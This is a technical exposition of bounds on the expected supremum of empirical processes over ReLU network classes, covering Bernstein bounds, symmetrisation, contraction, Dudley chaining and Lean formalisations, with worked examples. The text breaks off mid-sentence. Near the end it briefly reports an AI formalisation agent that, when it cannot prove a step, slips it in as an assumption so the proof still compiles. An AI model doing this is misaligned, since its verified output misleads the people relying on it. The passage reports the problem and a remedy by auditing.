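# Bounding the expected supremum of centred sums over neural-network classes, and when the bound gives a usable rate

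## The quantity to be bounded and why learning needs it

Empirical process theory, a branch of probability, studies how far averages over a random sample stray from the true means for many functions at once. Its oldest result, the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, establishes that as the sample grows, the share of sample points at or below a threshold x approaches the true probability at all thresholds simultaneously. Later work replaced thresholds with general classes of functions. Machine learning adopted the theory because training a model means using the data to choose one function from a large class, and a law of large numbers for a single function does not cover that case.

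Let Z₁, …, Z_n be independent draws from an unknown distribution P. For a function f of one data point, write P f for its true mean and P_n f for its average over the n observed points, a shorthand that Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, also use. The empirical process is the collection of differences (P_n − P) f, one for each f in the class. Giessing (2018), in *Four Lectures on Empirical Process Theory*, multiplies these differences by √n, as many textbooks do, so anyone comparing formulas has to divide by √n again. The quantity to bound is the expected supremum,

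E sup_f |(P_n − P) f|,

the expected value, over samples, of the largest gap in the class. The supremum runs over functions, not over inputs. Over an uncountable class it need not be a proper random variable at all. Giessing rules the problem out by assuming that some countable subset of the class comes arbitrarily close, at each point, to every function in it. Networks with a continuous activation meet this condition, since networks with rational weights will do.

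### The network class and the loss

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard regression model. A data point is a pair Z = (X, Y) with Y = f₀(X) + ξ, where f₀ is the unknown target function and ξ is noise with mean zero, independent of X. In the example used here to illustrate the bounds, X has d = 10 coordinates in [0, 1], and f₀ and the noise both take values in [−1, 1], so Y lies in [−2, 2].

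The networks have L = 3 layers of weights and two hidden layers of width W = 10, with the ReLU activation max(0, t) at each hidden unit. Every weight and bias is at most 1 in absolute value, and a final step clips the output to [−1, 1]. The first and second layers each have 10·10 weights and 10 biases, and the output layer has 10 weights and one bias, for a total of 110 + 110 + 11 = 231 parameters. The general formula in Jiao and colleagues, (L − 2)W² + LW + Wd + 1, gives the same number.

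For a network g, the squared loss at a data point is ℓ_g(x, y) = (y − g(x))². Its true mean Pℓ_g is the risk of g, and its sample average P_nℓ_g is the empirical risk. The empirical risk minimiser is the network in the class with the smallest empirical risk. The goal is a small excess risk, Pℓ_g − Pℓ_f₀. Because the noise has mean zero and is independent of X, expanding the square shows that this equals P(g − f₀)², the mean squared distance between g and the target f₀.

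### One function, fixed in advance

Pick a single network before seeing any data. Its loss lies between 0 and (2 + 1)² = 9. Hoeffding's inequality is a law of large numbers with explicit constants: if f takes values in [a, b], then

Pr(|P_n f − P f| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²).

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|P_n f − P f| ≤ (b − a) √(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

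with natural logarithms, here and everywhere below. For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a range of 9, the gap is at most 0.122.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of f. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. If f has variance at most σ² and never strays further than M from its mean, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|P_n f − P f| ≤ √(2σ² log(2/δ)/n) + M log(2/δ)/(3n).

Suppose the loss of the chosen network has variance 0.25, which is small for a loss that could in principle reach 9. The variance term is then 0.0136 and the term with M is 0.0011, so the total is about an eighth of Hoeffding's figure. The variance term behaves like the tail of a normal distribution. The term with M accounts for rare large values and falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

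### A function chosen with the data

Both inequalities apply to a function fixed before the sample is drawn. For each f, the average is off by more than the stated margin only on a set of bad samples, which has probability at most δ. But as Bousquet and colleagues point out, different functions have different bad sets. With a thousand functions and δ = 0.05, up to fifty of them may, on average, be off by more than the margin. Training looks for a small sample average, so it favours functions whose average happens to fall below their mean.

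Bousquet and colleagues give an extreme example, a classifier that memorises the sample. It returns the observed label at every sample point and the wrong label everywhere else. Its training error is 0 and, if P puts no weight on individual points, its true error is 1, at every sample size. This does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality, because the inequality applies to a function chosen independently of the sample, and the memorising classifier changes with the sample.

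*The Statistical Compass* (2026) states the corresponding fact for sets: the law of large numbers holds for each fixed set, but uniform convergence over all measurable sets is impossible. For example, the set of the n observed points has sample frequency 1 but probability 0 under a continuous distribution. Uniform convergence can still hold over an infinite class, as it does for thresholds in the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem. It depends on how many substantially different patterns of values the class can produce on a sample, and most of the theory consists of ways to measure this.

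### Where the supremum enters the risk

Let ĝ be the network that training returns, and let ḡ be any network in the class, chosen without looking at the data. Adding and subtracting terms gives an identity:

Pℓ_ĝ − Pℓ_f₀ = (P − P_n)ℓ_ĝ + [P_nℓ_ĝ − P_nℓ_ḡ] + (P_n − P)ℓ_ḡ + [Pℓ_ḡ − Pℓ_f₀].

The last bracket is the excess risk of ḡ. Taking the best ḡ in the class turns it into the approximation error, which is what the class would cost even with unlimited data. The bracket with two sample averages is at most the optimisation error, the gap between the empirical risk that training reached and the lowest empirical risk in the class. It vanishes for the empirical risk minimiser, and for real training it is a separate difficulty. What remains is two centred averages, one at ĝ and one at ḡ. Each is at most the supremum, and that is where the factor of 2 comes from:

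expected excess risk ≤ approximation error + 2 E sup_g |(P_n − P)ℓ_g| + expected optimisation error.

The factor of 2 is avoidable here. Since ḡ does not depend on the sample, (P_n − P)ℓ_ḡ has expectation zero, and Jiao and colleagues use this to reduce the factor to 1 for regression. The same argument does not apply to ĝ, which depends on the sample. In bounds that hold with high probability, such as the one in Bousquet and colleagues, (P_n − P)ℓ_ḡ still has to be bounded, and the simplest argument keeps the 2.

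Ding, Li and Xue (2024), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, reach a similar inequality for the excess loss ℓ_g − ℓ_f₀ when the target belongs to the class. They rightly call it pessimistic, because the supremum covers every network in the class, including terrible ones that no sensible training run would return. Restricting the supremum to networks near the target makes rates close to 1/n possible. Even the pessimistic version shows the tradeoff that *Deep learning* (2021) describes, in which a richer class should lower the approximation error but raise the estimation error, which comes from choosing within the class using a finite sample.

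### The bound for finitely many functions

Two quantities describe how large the functions in a class can get. An envelope is a function F with |f(x)| ≤ F(x) for every f in the class and every x. The smallest envelope is the pointwise supremum of |f| over the class, and any larger function is also an envelope. For the losses in the running example, the constant 9 is an envelope, and (|y| + 1)² is a tighter one. A variance bound is a number σ² with P f² ≤ σ² for every f in the class, so σ² also bounds the variance of every f.

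The second moment of the envelope can be much larger than that of any function in the class. Let X be uniform on [0, 1] and take the indicator functions of all subintervals of length 0.01. Every point lies in some subinterval, so any envelope is at least 1 everywhere, while P f² = 0.01 for each function.

Now take N functions with variance at most σ², none of which strays further than M from its mean. (If the constant U is an envelope, M = 2U always works, and M = U works for non-negative functions.) Then

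E max_j |(P_n − P) f_j| ≤ √(2σ² log(2N)/n) + M log(2N)/(3n).

*Bernstein's Inequality* (2023) gives a short proof, for sums instead of averages. Write S_j for the sum over the sample of f_j(Z_i) − P f_j, and let V be one of these centred summands. For 0 < t < 3/M, expand E exp(tV) as a power series. The linear term is zero. For k ≥ 2 the k-th moment is at most σ²M^(k−2), and k! ≥ 2·3^(k−2), so the remaining terms add up to at most a geometric series:

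E exp(tV) ≤ 1 + (t²σ²/2)/(1 − tM/3) ≤ exp[(t²σ²/2)/(1 − tM/3)].

The n data points are independent, so E exp(tS_j) is at most the n-th power of this. Jensen's inequality moves the maximum inside an exponential, and there a sum of N positive terms replaces the largest of them:

E max_j S_j ≤ (1/t) log Σ_j E exp(tS_j) ≤ (log N)/t + (nσ²t/2)/(1 − tM/3).

A small t makes the first term large and a large t makes the second one large. Their sum is smallest at t = 1/(M/3 + √(nσ²/(2 log N))), where it equals √(2nσ² log N) + (M/3) log N. Adding the N negatives −S_j to the list handles the absolute value and turns N into 2N, and dividing by n finishes the proof. The argument never requires the functions to be independent of one another, which is essential for networks because they are all evaluated on the same data.

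Neither term is an artefact of the proof. *Bernstein's Inequality* shows this with two examples:

- If each f_j is an independent coin flip worth ±σ, the scaled sums approach independent normal variables, whose expected maximum is at least ½√(log N). The variance term is therefore right up to a constant.
- If each f_j is close to M with probability 1/n and close to 0 otherwise, the sums behave like Poisson counts, and among many functions one will have hit its rare value several times. Here the term with M is right up to a factor of order log log N, which only reaches 6 once N exceeds 10^175.

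With a million functions, M = 9 and σ² = 0.25, log(2N) is about 14.5 and the bound comes to this:

| n | variance term | envelope term | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.269 | 0.435 | 0.705 |
| 1,000 | 0.085 | 0.044 | 0.129 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.031 |
| 100,000 | 0.0085 | 0.0004 | 0.0090 |

The envelope term is the larger of the two until n reaches about 260. The total grows slowly with the number of functions. At n = 10,000, increasing that number from a million to a trillion raises the total only from 0.031 to 0.046.

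### Two senses of "usable"

A bound can be usable in two senses: it shrinks at or near the best possible speed as n grows, or its value at the actual n is below the trivial bound. Minimax lower bounds establish the best possible speed by showing that no method can do better for every target in a given family. For the second sense, the network and the target in the running example both stay within [−1, 1], so the excess risk never exceeds 4 and a bound above 4 is vacuous. A stricter threshold is 1, because the network with all weights zero has excess risk P f₀² ≤ 1 and needs no data.

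Neither sense implies the other. A bound of 10⁶/n shrinks quickly but still equals 100 at n = 10,000. A bound of n^(−1/10) is about 0.5 at n = 1,000 but shrinks slowly from there.

The finite bound applies to the 231-parameter network if each parameter is stored in 32 bits. The class then contains at most 2^7392 networks, so log(2N) is about 5,124. The losses lie in [0, 9], so their variance is at most 81/4. If the class contains the target and training finds the exact empirical minimiser, the bound on the supremum also bounds the expected excess risk. At n = 10,000 the bound is 6.1, which is vacuous. It drops below 4 at roughly 20,000 data points and below 1 at roughly 237,000, and at a million it is 0.47. So whether the bound is informative for this tiny network depends on n, even though its rate is 1/√n throughout.

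### Counting functions that differ

The 32 bits in that calculation are arbitrary. With 64 the bound would be worse, and with exact real weights it would be infinite, although the networks would hardly have changed. The problem is the step that replaced a maximum by a sum. That step is as bad as if all the functions were independent, as Bousquet and colleagues remark of the closely related union bound. Giessing uses two infinite sequences to show the effect of dependence. The maximum of independent standard normal variables grows without limit as the sequence gets longer, but if every entry is the same variable, the maximum is just that variable.

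Covering numbers take account of this. They depend on a chosen distance between functions, for example the largest difference between their values. The covering number at radius ε is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain the class, and the entropy H(ε) is its natural logarithm. For the constant functions with values in [−1, 1], ten balls of radius 0.1 suffice, so the entropy at that radius is log 10, about 2.3, even though the class is infinite. For a ball of radius R in d-dimensional space, Giessing proves that (1 + 2R/ε)^d balls of radius ε are enough. With d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 21^10, or about 17 trillion, but its logarithm, which bounds the entropy, is only about 30.

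The entropy can then replace log N. We apply the finite bound to the centres of the balls and add a term for the distance, at most ε, between each function and its nearest centre. A smaller ε reduces that term but raises the entropy, so any single radius is a compromise.

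## Symmetrisation and chaining, step by step

Covering works only if two functions in the same ball give nearly the same value of (P_n − P) f, which depends on the unknown distribution P as well as the sample. Symmetrisation removes P by replacing the centred average with a sample average in which each term has a random sign. This introduces a factor of 2 into the bound. A function then matters only through its values at the n observed points. Chaining then covers the class at many radii rather than just one.

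### From the true mean to random signs

Alongside the sample Z₁, …, Z_n, imagine a second sample Z′₁, …, Z′_n, drawn independently from the same P. Nobody has to collect it, since it exists only inside the proof, and the literature calls it a ghost sample. Write P′_n for the average over it and E′ for the expectation over it alone. For each f, the expected value of P′_n f is P f, so

(P_n − P) f = E′ [(P_n − P′_n) f].

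The absolute value of an expectation is at most the expectation of the absolute value, and a supremum of expectations is at most the expectation of the supremum. Therefore

E sup_f |(P_n − P) f| ≤ E sup_f |(1/n) Σ_i (f(Z_i) − f(Z′_i))|.

Now pick an index i and swap Z_i with Z′_i. Both are independent draws from P, so the swap leaves the joint distribution of the 2n points unchanged, and with it the right-hand side. But the swap also reverses the sign of the i-th difference. So for any fixed pattern of signs s_i = ±1, inserting s_i in front of the i-th difference changes nothing, and the same holds on average over all patterns, which means that the s_i may be independent fair coin flips. The triangle inequality then splits the sum into one part for each sample. The two parts have the same distribution, because s_i and −s_i do, and this gives

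E sup_f |(P_n − P) f| ≤ 2 E sup_f |(1/n) Σ_i s_i f(Z_i)|.

The expectation on the right, without the 2, is the Rademacher complexity of the class, written R_n. Averaging over the signs with the sample held fixed gives the empirical Rademacher complexity R̂_n, and R_n is the mean of R̂_n over samples. Both measure how well the class can match random signs. A class that can produce every pattern of ±1 on the sample has R̂_n = 1, and a single function with values in [−1, 1] has R̂_n at most 1/√n.

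With the sample fixed, each function is a list of n numbers, and only the signs are random. Giessing notes that f(Z_i) may have only a few finite moments, but the signed sum, given the sample, is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable. The conditional calculation therefore doesn't need the term for rare large values in Bernstein's inequality, although those values still affect the size of the numbers in the list.

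### How much the factor of 2 loses

A matching inequality holds in the other direction, provided that the functions are centred first:

½ E sup_f |(1/n) Σ_i s_i (f(Z_i) − P f)| ≤ E sup_f |(P_n − P) f|.

Giessing's proof fixes the signs and splits the sum into the indices with s_i = +1 and those with s_i = −1. Adding the missing terms to either partial sum cannot decrease its expected supremum, again by Jensen's inequality, because those terms have mean zero and are independent of the ones already there. So each partial sum has an expected supremum no larger than that of the full sum, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2. For centred functions, symmetrisation therefore loses a factor of at most 4 in total.

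The centring matters. Take a class whose only member is the constant function 1. Its centred average is always zero, yet its Rademacher complexity is the mean absolute value of an average of n coin flips, about 0.8/√n. In general,

R_n ≤ 2 E sup_f |(P_n − P) f| + sup_f |P f| / √n.

For the squared losses of the running example, the last term could reach 9/√n, or 0.09 at n = 10,000. That is acceptable for a slow rate, but it would dominate a bound meant to fall like 1/n. The usual remedy is to subtract a fixed function, such as the loss of the target, from every loss before symmetrising.

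### One-sided and two-sided suprema

Dropping the absolute values from the proof leaves it intact. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) states both versions. The one-sided version is

E sup_f (P_n − P) f ≤ 2 E sup_f (1/n) Σ_i s_i f(Z_i),

and the two-sided version follows by applying it to the class enlarged with the negative of every function, since |a| is the larger of a and −a.

The one-sided supremum of (P − P_n)ℓ_g is enough to bound the expected excess risk of an empirical risk minimiser, because the other centred average has expectation zero. Swapping P and P_n makes no difference after symmetrisation, since the signs are symmetric. Bounding the difference between training and test error in both directions requires the two-sided supremum.

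Adding a fixed function h to every member of the class also leaves the one-sided complexity unchanged, since the extra sum Σ s_i h(Z_i) has expectation zero. A class containing a single function therefore has one-sided complexity zero, whatever the function's mean. The two quantities are easy to confuse because authors use the same name and symbol for both. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) defines them separately for this reason and proves lemmas for passing between them.

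### Removing the loss

Covers and parameter counts describe the networks g, but the supremum runs over the losses ℓ_g. The contraction principle closes this gap. If φ₁, …, φ_n are functions of one real variable, each with slope at most Λ, then for a fixed sample

E sup_g Σ_i s_i φ_i(g(X_i)) ≤ Λ E sup_g Σ_i s_i g(X_i).

The proof replaces one φ_i at a time. Suppose Λ = 1, hold all signs except s₁ fixed, and let u(g) be the part of the sum without the first term. Averaging over the two values of s₁ gives

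½ sup_{g,g′} [u(g) + u(g′) + φ₁(g(X₁)) − φ₁(g′(X₁))].

The φ₁ values differ by at most |g(X₁) − g′(X₁)|. Exchanging g and g′ does not change u(g) + u(g′), so we can drop the absolute value, and the resulting expression equals the average over s₁ of sup_g [u(g) + s₁ g(X₁)]. Repeating this for the other indices finishes the proof.

The argument allows a different φ_i at each data point, which squared loss requires because φ_i(t) = (Y_i − t)² depends on Y_i. In the running example, t lies in [−1, 1] and Y_i in [−2, 2], so the slope of φ_i is at most 2·3 = 6 in absolute value. Symmetrisation contributes another factor of 2, so the expected one-sided supremum of (P − P_n)ℓ_g is at most 12 times the one-sided Rademacher complexity of the networks.

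The principle is weaker with absolute values. The version that Giessing quotes has an extra factor of 2, which raises the constant in front of the complexity from 12 to 24. It also requires φ_i(0) = 0, which squared loss violates. Subtracting Y_i² from the loss makes this condition hold and changes the supremum by at most the fluctuation of one fixed function, which here is at most 2/√n in expectation.

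### One cover, on the sample

Fix the sample and measure the distance between two functions by their root mean square difference on it,

‖f − g‖_n = √((1/n) Σ_i (f(Z_i) − g(Z_i))²).

For N fixed functions with ‖f_j‖_n ≤ r, the finite-class inequality, known as Massart's lemma, is

E max_j (1/n) Σ_i s_i f_j(Z_i) ≤ r √(2 log N / n).

The proof is the same as for the finite bound for centred averages, except that the exponential moment is simpler to bound. A random sign s satisfies E exp(t s a) = cosh(ta) ≤ exp(t²a²/2) for every real t, so only the variance term remains, with r² in place of σ².

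Now let H(ε) be the entropy of the class on the sample, in the norm ‖·‖_n, and cover the class at radius ε. Each f differs from its nearest centre by a function of norm at most ε, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a signed average of such a function is at most ε, however the signs fall. If all the centres have norm at most r, the one-sided complexity satisfies

R̂_n ≤ ε + r √(2H(ε)/n).

The entropy term is larger than necessary because it multiplies the full size r of the functions by a factor that grows with the number of balls at the finest radius. Neighbouring centres have nearly equal signed averages, but the bound allows them to differ as much as any two functions in the class.

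### A chain of covers

Chaining uses coarse covers for the large differences and fine covers for the small ones. Suppose ‖f‖_n ≤ r throughout the class, and set ε_j = r/2^j. At radius ε₀ = r a single ball around the zero function covers everything. For each j = 1, …, J, choose a smallest cover at radius ε_j, and let π_j f be the centre nearest to f, with π₀ f = 0. Then

f = Σ_{j=1}^{J} (π_j f − π_{j−1} f) + (f − π_J f).

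The leftover f − π_J f contributes at most ε_J, by Cauchy–Schwarz. Each link of the chain is short, because both of its ends are close to f:

‖π_j f − π_{j−1} f‖_n ≤ ε_j + ε_{j−1} = 3ε_j.

And there are few links at each level, even though the class may be infinite. A link is a pair of centres, so their number is at most N(ε_j) N(ε_{j−1}) ≤ N(ε_j)², where N is the covering number, and its logarithm is at most 2H(ε_j). Massart's lemma bounds the expected largest signed average of a link at level j by

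3ε_j √(4H(ε_j)/n) = 6ε_j √(H(ε_j)/n).

Summing over the levels gives R̂_n ≤ ε_J + (6/√n) Σ_{j=1}^{J} ε_j √H(ε_j). To turn the sum into an integral, note that ε_j is twice the length of the interval from ε_{j+1} to ε_j, and that H is at least H(ε_j) on that interval. So each term of the sum is at most 2∫√H(ε) dε over it. Finally, given a cut-off δ below r/2, choose J as large as possible subject to ε_{J+1} ≥ δ. Then ε_{J+2} < δ, so ε_J < 4δ, and

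R̂_n ≤ 4δ + (12/√n) ∫_δ^{r/2} √H(ε) dε.

This is Dudley's entropy integral with a lower cut-off, as Sonoda and colleagues state it. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) calls its version the refined Dudley integral. Jiao and colleagues use the same constants but integrate up to r, which gives a slightly weaker bound. The constant 12 is the product of a factor of 3 from the length of a link, 2 from counting pairs in Massart's lemma, and 2 from replacing the sum with an integral.

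The bound is one-sided. Adding the negatives to the class gives the two-sided complexity and at most doubles every covering number, so the same bound holds with H + log 2 in place of H. Symmetrisation introduces a factor of 2, so the bound for the supremum of the centred averages is twice the whole complexity bound.

The bound holds for each sample separately, so the entropy in it may vary from sample to sample. Replacing that entropy with its largest value over all samples of size n removes this dependence, and the bound on R̂_n then holds for R_n too. A cover in the sup norm also works for every sample, because ‖f − g‖_n never exceeds ‖f − g‖_∞, the largest difference between f and g over all inputs.

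### Entropy that grows like a logarithm

Suppose that r = 1 and H(ε) = v log(1/ε), as happens, up to constants, when v parameters describe the class. The integral converges at zero, so δ can be 0. The integral of √log(1/ε) from 0 to 1 is √π/2, about 0.886, and

R̂_n ≤ 12 · 0.886 · √(v/n) ≈ 10.6 √(v/n).

(Stopping at 1/2, as the proof allows, lowers the constant to 7.5.) One cover at radius 1/√n gives, since H(1/√n) = ½ v log n,

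R̂_n ≤ 1/√n + √(v log n / n).

So chaining removes a factor of √log n. *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) describes the same improvement for classifiers of VC dimension V. Vapnik's original bounds on the expected excess risk contained an extra logarithmic factor, and chaining reduced them to a constant times √(V/n). When 2 ≤ V ≤ n, no method improves on this order uniformly over all distributions for which the class contains the best classifier.

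At realistic sample sizes, though, the single cover gives the smaller bound. Ignoring the small 1/√n term, chaining gives a lower value only when log n exceeds 10.6², about 113, or n above about 10⁴⁹. With the sharper constant 7.5, the threshold is still about 10²⁴. For illustration, take v = 231, the number of parameters in the running example, although the true entropy of the network has additional constants inside the logarithm. At n = 10,000 the single cover gives 0.47 and chaining gives 1.6. The network outputs lie in [−1, 1], so the complexity can never exceed 1 and the chaining bound is vacuous here.

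Chaining is still useful for such classes because it settles the correct order and shows that the logarithm was an artefact of the single-cover method. But someone who wants a number for a class with a finite parameter count should also compute the single-cover bound and use whichever bound is smaller.

### Entropy that grows like a power

For richer classes the choice of argument changes the exponent. Let r = 1 and H(ε) = ε^(−γ). Functions on [0, 1]^d with slope at most 1 have entropy of this order with γ = d. The chaining bound becomes

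4δ + (12/√n) ∫_δ^1 ε^(−γ/2) dε,

and the behaviour of the integral near zero decides the rest.

If γ < 2, the integral converges at zero and equals 2/(2 − γ). With δ = 0 the bound is 24/((2 − γ)√n). This has order 1/√n, as for a class with finitely many parameters, but the constant tends to infinity as γ approaches 2.

If γ = 2, the integral is log(1/δ). Setting the derivative of the bound with respect to δ to zero gives δ = 3/√n, where the bound is (12/√n)(1 + log(√n/3)), roughly 6 log n/√n.

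If γ > 2, the integral is at most 2δ^(1−γ/2)/(γ − 2) and grows rapidly as δ shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = (9/n)^(1/γ), and the bound becomes

(4γ/(γ − 2)) · (9/n)^(1/γ),

which is of order n^(−1/γ). In this regime the leftover and the finest links dominate.

For the single cover, the two terms ε and √(2ε^(−γ)/n) have the same order when ε = n^(−1/(2+γ)), and the total is then 2.41 n^(−1/(2+γ)). That exponent is worse than the chaining exponent for every γ. The constants again favour the single cover for a while:

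| γ | chaining | single cover | chaining gives less when n exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 n^(−1/2) | 2.41 n^(−1/3) | about 1 million |
| 2 | (6 log n − 1.2) n^(−1/2) | 2.41 n^(−1/4) | about 1.5 million |
| 4 | 13.9 n^(−1/4) | 2.41 n^(−1/6) | about 1.3 billion |

If the entropy is Aε^(−γ) instead, both bounds depend on n and A only through n/A, so the thresholds in the last column are multiplied by A.

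The slow order for γ > 2 is a real property of such classes. Let X be uniform on [0, 1]^d, and let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest sample point, capped at 1. The slope of f is at most 1, so f belongs to the class, and f is zero at every sample point. The n balls of radius ρ around the sample points have total volume at most a constant times nρ^d. If ρ is a small enough multiple of n^(−1/d), at least half of the cube therefore lies further than ρ from all the data. The true mean of f is then at least ρ/2, so the supremum is at least of order n^(−1/d). For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the gap between the true mean and the sample mean of f is at least 0.16.

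All three regimes concern the supremum over the full class. Restricting the supremum to functions with small variance changes the rates, and deriving the new rates requires bounds that depend on σ.

### Where Dudley's integral is loose

Dudley's bound can exceed the true expected supremum by more than a constant factor. To see why, write it as a sum. Let T₀ ⊂ T₁ ⊂ … be finite subsets of the class, with one function in T₀ and at most 2^(2^i) functions in T_i. These sizes make √log |T_i| at most 2^(i/2), so a link at level i costs about 2^(i/2) times its length. The chain for one function f then costs about Σ_i 2^(i/2) d(f, T_i), where d(f, T_i) is the distance from f to the nearest member of T_i. Talagrand's functional takes the worst function and then the best sequence of subsets:

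γ₂ = inf over sequences of sup_f Σ_i 2^(i/2) d(f, T_i).

The symbol γ₂ is unrelated to the entropy exponent γ. *Towards a Banach Space Chernoff Bound for Markov Chains via Chaining Arguments* (2025) gives this definition with the same set sizes. Bounding the supremum by γ₂ is known as generic chaining. *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity II* (2016) explains that Dudley's bound results from moving the supremum inside the sum, so that every level contributes the distance of its own worst function. Dudley's bound corresponds to spreading each T_i as evenly as possible over the class. If different functions are worst at different levels, the sum of the worst distances can be much larger than the sum for any one function.

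Ellipsoids are the classical example of the gap, and *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity* (2015) gives semiaxes for which it appears. Suppose the value lists of the class fill the ellipsoid Σ_k t_k²/b_k² ≤ 1, with b_k = 1/(√k log k) and k running from 2 to n + 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the largest value of Σ s_k t_k over the ellipsoid is √(Σ b_k²) for every pattern of signs, which is below 1.46 for all n. For Dudley's sum, a comparison of volumes shows that 2^(2^i) balls cannot cover the ellipsoid at a radius below half of b_k at k = 2^i. Level i therefore contributes at least a constant times 1/i, so the sum grows without limit, though only like log log n. Dudley's sum ignores the fact that a point far from T_i at one level must extend along the axes near k = 2^i, which leaves it little room along the other axes and so keeps it close to the subsets at the other levels.

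Generic chaining is sharp for Gaussian processes, where normal variables replace the signs. Talagrand proved in 1987 that the expected supremum lies between two universal constant multiples of a quantity equivalent to γ₂. *A Bayesian Proof and Interpretation of Talagrand's Majorizing Measure Theorem* (Zadik, 2026) gives a short proof of the lower bound, which is the harder half, by comparing the integrated errors of two estimators of a signal in Gaussian noise. The error of maximum likelihood equals twice the expected supremum. The error of the optimal Bayesian estimator cannot be larger, and it is at least a constant times Talagrand's quantity. *On the structure of marginals in high dimensions* (2026) remarks that the theorem gives a probabilistic meaning to a quantity that looks purely metric.

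For random signs, the best bound splits each function into two pieces, and bounds one by generic chaining and the other by its sum of absolute values, ignoring cancellation between signs. The second piece is needed because a signed sum never exceeds the sum of absolute values, whereas a Gaussian sum can. Bednorz and Latała proved in 2014 that this bound is tight up to constants, and *A Bayesian Proof of the Bernoulli Theorem* (2026) gives a new proof. The term 4δ in Dudley's bound plays a similar role to the absolute sums, since it bounds the leftover without using the signs.

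Dudley's integral is still the standard tool for analysing neural networks, because generic chaining requires subsets adapted to the class and its universal constants are large or unspecified. Generic chaining is more useful as a check on Dudley's bound, which already has the right order for a VC class.

### Mistakes that invalidate the bound

The cover has to be in the norm on the sample or in a larger one. Using the norm of the true distribution, √(P(f − g)²), is an easy mistake, because variances under P appear everywhere else in the theory. For example, suppose P is continuous and the class consists of the indicators of all finite sets of points. Any two of them agree with probability 1, so a single ball of radius zero covers the class in this norm. The entropy is then zero at every radius, and Dudley's integral would give zero. The actual supremum is 1, attained by the indicator of the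 sample.

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) measures distance on the sample by the plain Euclidean norm, without dividing by √n, so its bound is 4α/√n + (12/n) times the entropy integral from α to √n. This is equivalent to the version that divides by √n, but using an entropy formula from one in the other makes the radius wrong by a factor of √n.

The cover may depend on the sample but not on the signs, as Jiao and colleagues stress. Massart's lemma applies to a list of functions fixed before the signs are drawn. If the cover could depend on the signs, it might consist of only the function that best matches them, and the lemma would give a bound of zero for a class of any size. For the same reason, symmetrisation has to come before covering. In the original centred averages, the randomness comes from the sample, so a cover chosen by looking at the sample is not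 a fixed list.

A third error is to set δ = 0. When γ ≥ 2, the integral from zero is infinite, so the bound is vacuous at every n. Choosing a suitable δ > 0 for each n still proves that the supremum tends to zero.

### Computer-checked versions

Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and since 2025 several groups have written this part of the theory in it. Sonoda and colleagues, one of the early groups, formalised symmetrisation with the factor 2, Massart's lemma, a high-probability version of the bound, and Dudley's integral with the cut-off, in the form derived above. They wrote most of it by hand over more than two years and used language models mainly for routine rewriting. They also showed that an uncountable class of bounded functions causes no trouble if the index set has a countable dense subset and is first countable (a mild topological condition), and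 if f(x) varies continuously with the index at each x.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, proved Dudley's integral bound in Lean for general sub-Gaussian processes, with constant 12√2 ≈ 17 and the integral starting at zero. Their theorem assumes that this integral is finite, so it covers only γ < 2, whereas the version by Sonoda and colleagues covers all three regimes. The library has about 30,000 lines, and its later parts apply the bound to classes restricted to functions near the target. People designed the proofs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the Lean code, over roughly 500 hours of supervised work.

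The symmetrisation step for classifiers bounds the probability that some classifier's error on the second sample exceeds its error on the first by a given margin. That probability is defined only if the event is measurable. Earlier work required the supremum to be Borel measurable. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, shows that a weaker condition suffices, in which the event may differ from a Borel set by a subset of a set of probability zero. Gupta also constructs a class that meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one.

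The most recent library in this group is version 0.4.0 of Robert Sneiderman's FormalSLT. It covers symmetrisation, Massart's lemma, contraction, entropy estimates and chaining up to continuous entropy integrals, and includes the conditions on boundaries and separability in the theorems.

A proof that Lean accepts is correct for the statement as written, but a person still needs to check the statement. Zhang and colleagues caught three false statements in their own library that had survived repeated review by the AI. One needed control of the ratio N(ε)/N(2ε), which does not follow from the class having finite covers. In each case the AI kept failing to complete the proof and suggested ever larger restructurings, until a person found a counterexample. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a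 less visible failure from a neighbouring branch of statistics. An AI agent that cannot prove a step may add it to the theorem as an assumption, and the result still compiles. Their remedy is an auditing agent that traces every assumption to a passage in the textbook. For Dudley's integral, the assumptions to compare with the textbook are the norm of the cover, the cut-off, and whether the supremum is one-sided.

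## How the envelope and the variance enter the bound

For a fixed sample, the upper limit of Dudley's integral depends on σ_n, the largest root mean square of any function in the class on that sample, so σ_n² is the supremum of P_n f² over the class. σ_n varies from sample to sample, whereas σ² bounds the variance under the true distribution. The crudest way to remove σ_n is to replace it with the envelope. A more careful argument keeps σ in the bound but adds a second term.

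### Pollard's bound

Let ‖F‖ = √(P F²) be the L2 norm of the envelope, and let ‖F‖_Q be the same quantity under another distribution Q. The entropy on the sample also varies, and the uniform entropy integral removes this dependence by taking the worst case:

J(δ) = ∫_0^δ sup_Q √(1 + log N(ε‖F‖_Q, Q)) dε.

Here N(r, Q) is the covering number at radius r in the L2 norm of Q, and the supremum runs over all distributions Q on finitely many points, including the empirical distribution P_n. Radii are fractions of the envelope's norm, so δ = 1 corresponds to a radius equal to that norm. The 1 under the root accounts for the log 2 that a two-sided supremum adds to the entropy, since log 2 < 1.

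A change of variables in Dudley's integral now gives, for each sample and with absolute values inside the supremum,

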